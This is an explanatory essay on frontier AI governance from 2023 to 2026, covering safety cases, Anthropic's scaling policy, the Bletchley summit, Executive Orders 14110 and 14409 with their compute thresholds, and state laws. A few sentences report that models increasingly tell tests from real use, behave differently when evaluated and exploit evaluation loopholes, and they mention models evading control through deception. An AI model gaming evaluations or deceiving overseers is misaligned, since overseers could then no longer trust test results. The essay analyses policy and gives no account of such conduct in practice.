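The journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, with a 25th author. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that each year investment in training the leading models was tripling, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates increase effective training power roughly tenfold a year.

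The most important change was to put the burden of proof on developers. In 2023 the researchers had wanted regulators to test models for dangerous capabilities. They now stressed that a test can reveal such a capability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. They therefore argued that developers should have to make a safety case, as manufacturers do in aviation and medical devices. This is a structured argument, made of falsifiable claims, in which the developer identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and shows that the system will not cross agreed red lines. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts examine the argument and hold the developer liable if the claims proved false.

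The researchers also wanted outside auditors to have access to a model's internals, and permission to fine-tune it, from the start of development. Access to the internals would let auditors use probes like those Apollo Research tested for detecting deception, and fine-tuning would let them see what the model could do without its refusals. The proposed rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed, so people with different expectations about AI could agree on the same law.

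A safety case depends on good evidence, which has become harder to get. The 2024 paper warned that models might behave differently when they are being evaluated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This strengthens the argument against trusting a clean test result, but it also makes a convincing safety case harder to write.

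### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous capability in advance and promises specific safeguards if its models turn out to have it. Anthropic had published the best-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

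In issue 23, the Center for AI Safety objected that such policies could not restrain armies. It also pointed out that Anthropic had promised only to put security measures in place before building dangerous models, not to avoid building them. The issue described Anthropic's new Long-Term Benefit Trust as well. A majority of the company's board would answer to the trust's five members, who had no financial stake in the company. The trust could limit investors' influence, but it gave no outsider the power to enforce the policy.

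The British government encouraged other companies to follow. Its non-binding guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), advised them to define each threshold so precisely that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It also advised them to set lower warning thresholds and prepare to pause.

Six companies published their own policies on the same day, 27 October. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, gave each company's policies 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the government's 42 recommended practices.

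| Company | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Little on collecting and auditing training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on sharing information or outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Securing model weights and monitoring misuse |

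The scores count every practice equally and rate what the companies wrote, not what they did. That distinction matters because only Anthropic had published an if-then policy. In *Thoughts on the AI safety summit company policies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also preferred Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, because they took the risks more seriously. But he judged DeepMind's policy much worse than OpenAI's, although the two scored almost the same on the checklist.

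The G7 code of conduct was less demanding. Companies that chose to follow it would evaluate catastrophic risks, invest in cybersecurity, and detect and prevent misuse, but it set no threshold at which they had to stop. Participants at Bletchley still expected it to become a baseline for frontier developers, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

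If-then commitments spread quickly afterwards. Mobile World Live (2024) reported that 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are still voluntary.

Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause on 24 February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its policy. It attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. They had good reason to, since competition was the pressure that the promise had to withstand. But the scientists had wanted independent scrutiny as well as firm promises,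 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does provide for risk reports and external review.

### Seven models for an international institution

In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an "IAEA" for superintelligence, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. *International AI Institutions*, the Legal Priorities Project review that CAIS summarised in issue 24, collects 49 proposals for new institutions and sorts them by what each would do.

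| Function | Usual example | A difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and technology companies restrict access to data |
| Build a political consensus | UN climate convention | Wide membership can produce a very weak agreement |
| Coordinate regulation | World Trade Organization | Standards may change too slowly, and states need a reason to join |
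| Enforce standards | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency dates from 1957 but gained stronger powers of verification only in 1997 |
| Respond to emergencies | UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | A response may come too late |
| Conduct joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | It could draw safety researchers away from companies and leak advanced models |
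| Share benefits | The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | It could spread dangerous technology |

One institution can serve more than one function. The IAEA appears twice because it both polices nuclear technology and helps countries use it, and that help gives them a reason to accept inspections. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often include inspections but not that help. The Carnegie Endowment's paper predicted that the world would get several overlapping institutions instead of a single one, and events so far support this prediction.

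The British prime minister's plans covered only a small part of the table. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) announced an international expert panel and a British AI Safety Institute. He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Bengio and colleagues had argued that this lack of understanding was a reason to give governments legal powers early, so that they could find out what companies were building. Sunak's approach was quicker, but it left the institute dependent on companies' cooperation.

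The expert panel fits the scientific model, and Sunak named the IPCC as the inspiration. The panel led to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio and first published in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominators listed in the report include China but not the United States.

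The resemblance to the IPCC is limited. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over their text, took only technical feedback from the panel and made no policy recommendations. They can therefore write more quickly and frankly, but no government has to accept their findings.

The Center for AI Safety thought the institute might become a "CERN for AI", in which countries would do research together and oversee development centrally, though it noted that few details were available. The institute instead became a British body that tests AI models, whereas CERN belongs to its member states. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as a permanent version of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce, with the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind as partners. None of the seven models matches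 it exactly. Its work is most like that of the IAEA's inspectors, but no treaty gives it a right of access. It is now called the AI Security Institute, and its staff help run the secretariat of Bengio's report.

### What the summit agreed

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure of control. They made non-binding commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country.

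A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. China was not included. The group agreed that governments should take part in testing models before and after release, and the countries planned to share results where it was safe. The companies did not promise to delay the release of models that did badly in tests.

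This was a modest start on one of the scientists' proposals, access before release. Neither statement covered licensing, liability or companies' research budgets. Some participants wanted more, and the UK Government's summary lists ideas that they left for later summits, including turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, and presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. Bengio and colleagues included the last of these in the *Science* version six months later.

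Other critics objected to the agenda itself. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) published an open letter from more than 100 organisations and experts, including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on speculative risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They said algorithms were already getting people fired, profiling loan applicants unfairly and directing discredited forms of predictive policing.

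The complaint about who attended the summit is hard to rebut, since people already affected by these systems had little say. On the choice of risks, Bengio and colleagues had argued in their October paper that present and future harms often share causes and remedies, so governments need not choose between them. Many of the paper's demands, such as incident reports and liability, could help with both. But attention is limited, and the critics' worry has proved partly justified. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the first edition had covered. They intended the report to complement work on broader concerns, including work by a new United Nations scientific panel.

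## Executive Order 14110 and what replaced it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can use only powers the president already has, and a later president can revoke it. Most of Biden's order directed agencies to write guidance and reports, but a few paragraphs put duties on AI companies.

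For those, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president steer industry, and collect information from it, for the national defence. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". To fit the definition, a model had to

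- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means without human labels
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters
- be useful in a wide range of contexts
- perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model fitted the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible because fine-tuning can remove safeguards, as CAIS had told readers in issue 24.

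Companies had to report the training they were doing or planning, who held the finished weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to fix problems the tests revealed or to hold back models that did badly.

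### The thresholds in numbers

Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be good at designing weapons, so companies could not have known from the definition alone whether they had to report. Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim ones. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

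A developer can estimate training compute in advance. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore needs about 6ND operations. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26, just over the order's threshold of 10^26. The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these N counts only the active ones.

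A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take 29 days. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so a cluster at the threshold would have held about 100,000 of them.

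The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller. It also mattered sooner, since EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold. But a model trained with 10^23 operations can have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters required by the definition in Biden's order. The order did not make clear whether developers had to report such a model.

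### How accurate was issue 25?

CAIS had about a day to summarise a very long document. It got the main point right, telling readers that the order gave the government visibility into AI development but did not make companies adopt adequate safety practices. But several details were wrong or overstated.

In issue 25, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that companies must "notify the White House" before training begins and share their test results with it, but the Commerce Department was to collect the reports for the federal government. Companies had to report "ongoing or planned" training, which comes close to requiring advance notice but doesn't set a fixed deadline. CAIS described the threshold as significantly more computing power than GPT-4 had used. That is fair for general models, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of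 the limit. But CAIS left out the far lower limit for biological models, which is odd given its summary's emphasis on pandemics.

The largest error concerned cloud computing, where customers rent machines in someone else's data centre. According to CAIS, any foreign customer of an American cloud company would have to verify their identity to the US government. Biden had only instructed Commerce to propose rules. One would require cloud companies to report foreigners who trained very large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Another would require them to ensure that foreign resellers verified customers' identities, so resellers would do the checking instead of the government.

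CAIS said the order required federally funded research to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen out dangerous sequences. That goal was at least two steps away. The White House science office had 180 days to write a screening framework, and agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to make compliance a condition of their grants. A supplier's own attestation could be enough to show compliance. Private buyers faced no such condition. CAIS also said there would be a report on the biological risks of open-source AI, apparently merging a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity with a separate consultation on open weights.

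### Is computing power a good trigger?

The argument for compute thresholds is mostly practical. Developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will take before they start, outsiders can check the figure against chips and electricity bills, and almost no university or small company can afford a run large enough to be covered. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds on these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

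Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), replied that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, partly because algorithms improve. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, writing in *Science*, cited a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency per year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take only about 6 × 10^24 three years later. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, rivalled the best American chatbots of the time on many tests, though it was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. That figure follows from its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

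Developers can also use compute after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it ran for longer, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover that extra computation. A small model can also gain some of a large model's ability by training on its outputs, which takes relatively little compute.

Biden's order told the commerce secretary to update the conditions regularly, which only partly answers the point about algorithms. Commerce could have lowered the threshold to 10^25 or 10^24, but each cut would have covered more harmless models and small developers, and the measure's main appeal is that it spares them. A training compute threshold also doesn't measure the computation a model does while answering. The defence of the threshold still seems good enough for this order, because a company wrongly caught by it only had to file a report, but the same threshold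 would be a poor way to decide who may release a model.

The number of models above the 10^26 threshold is hard to determine because the leading American developers don't publish their training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was probably the first. Epoch projected that year that about ten models would be above the threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The reports that would have given the government an actual count had stopped by the time Epoch made these projections.

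### Unfinished rules and revocation

The reporting duty took effect. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. Commerce proposed its cloud rules the same month, and in September 2024 it proposed quarterly reports on models and clusters. In the September draft, Commerce used its power to revise the order's thresholds, raising the link speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for training models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. Commerce finished neither set of rules before Biden left office.

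Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and attributed the revocation to an order of 23 January. That order, issued three days after the revocation, told officials to find and undo what agencies had done under Biden's policy. "Paralyze" is hard to defend as a description of the reporting duties, which stopped no model. By Epoch's estimates, no general-purpose model above the main threshold had been publicly released.

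Some of the work outlived the order. NIST's guidance on generative AI remained available for voluntary use. The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up to do much of the testing, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The consultation on open-weight models had already ended with a July 2024 report that advised the government to monitor them but not yet restrict them. Trump ordered a revision of the DNA-screening framework in May 2025. The 10^26 figure, which California's legislators copied into law, may last the longest.

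### Executive Order 14409

For over a year, Trump's policy was to remove obstacles to AI development. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was remarkably good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration drafted an order on frontier models but withdrew it on 21 May. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the draft would have asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release, and the president reportedly feared that it would hold back American companies in competition with Chinese ones.

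Trump signed a milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It has three main provisions on frontier models.

- Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The purpose of this early access is to let defenders secure critical infrastructure.
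- Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

Measuring ability directly avoids the main weakness of Biden's threshold, since a model that hacks well would count even if it was trained with little compute. But officials can't run the benchmark until there is a model to test, and because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't work out alone where the line is, as anyone could with 6ND. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, while Biden's definition included biological weapons and loss of control as well.

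### A voluntary scheme and its critics

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added two days later that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, that companies submit closed models under agreed security terms, and that open models are expressly left unrestricted once released. In issue 24, CAIS had worried most about open models, which nobody can recall after release. Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, have little reason to volunteer anyway.

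*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is not really voluntary, based on what happened that June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from the intelligence firm Stratfor, reported that the government had vetted the recipients. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

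The disclaimer limits only the section it appears in and leaves export controls untouched, so the government can keep the framework voluntary while holding a separate power over anyone who declines. In May, two commentators in Lawfare called the withdrawn draft's vetting provision "conspicuously hands-off" and compared it to letting defenders kick the tyres. They were right about the text, and the final order asked for even less time, but they wrote before Commerce acted against Anthropic.

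The critics' evidence consists of one forced withdrawal and one delay of about twelve days. The Center for American Progress itself conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic has since begun selling a newer Fable model to the public. Still, a company that saw a competitor lose its product would be rash to refuse a request. "Licensing" may be too generous a term, because a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) similarly objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

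The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework. It supported rigorous testing of frontier models but objected that the executive branch was now choosing who could release and use them with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later that month, the group narrowed its request to four categories of records and reached an agreement with the government. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

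The government refused on 30 October, withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reviews the index, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a draft order said to cover the legal authority for the scheme, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The government cited grounds including national security and commercial confidentiality, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on them.

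Even without the contents of the messages, their dates are the best support yet for the critics' view. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the framework was complete, so officials were evidently approving recipients before they had finished the rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which can test only what companies choose to share.

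Trump has meanwhile gone back to relying on companies' promises. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explained that it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

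### The scientists' demands and the state laws

With no federal statute, the states have come closest to writing the scientists' demands into law. California's SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) lists New York's deadline for reporting critical incidents as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

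| Scientists' demand in October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | No | No |
| Registration of models | Reports on models above the thresholds | New York registers large developers, not models |
| Incident reports | No | California and New York |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | California |
| Monitoring of supercomputers | Reports on large clusters | No |
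| Government access before release | Test results only | No, but Illinois requires outside audits from 2028 |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | No | Fines for breaking the new rules |
| Power to license or pause development | No | No |
| If-then commitments | No | Large developers must publish safety frameworks |

California's law improves on Biden's threshold in one respect by counting compute spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations. It also makes company promises partly enforceable, since the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes that framework and may weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification. So in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. The audits in Illinois should make such frameworks easier to check, but an auditor can't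 add a promise that the company chose not to make.

These laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that a federal task force set up in January 2026 is ready to challenge state AI laws, and that SB 53 is a possible target. The firm also says the administration wants Congress to replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

Neither Biden's order nor the states gave any official the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, which was the scientists' most drastic demand. The federal government nevertheless kept one off the market in June 2026 by using export controls, which were designed for foreign trade. The scientists had wanted a licensing authority set up in advance.
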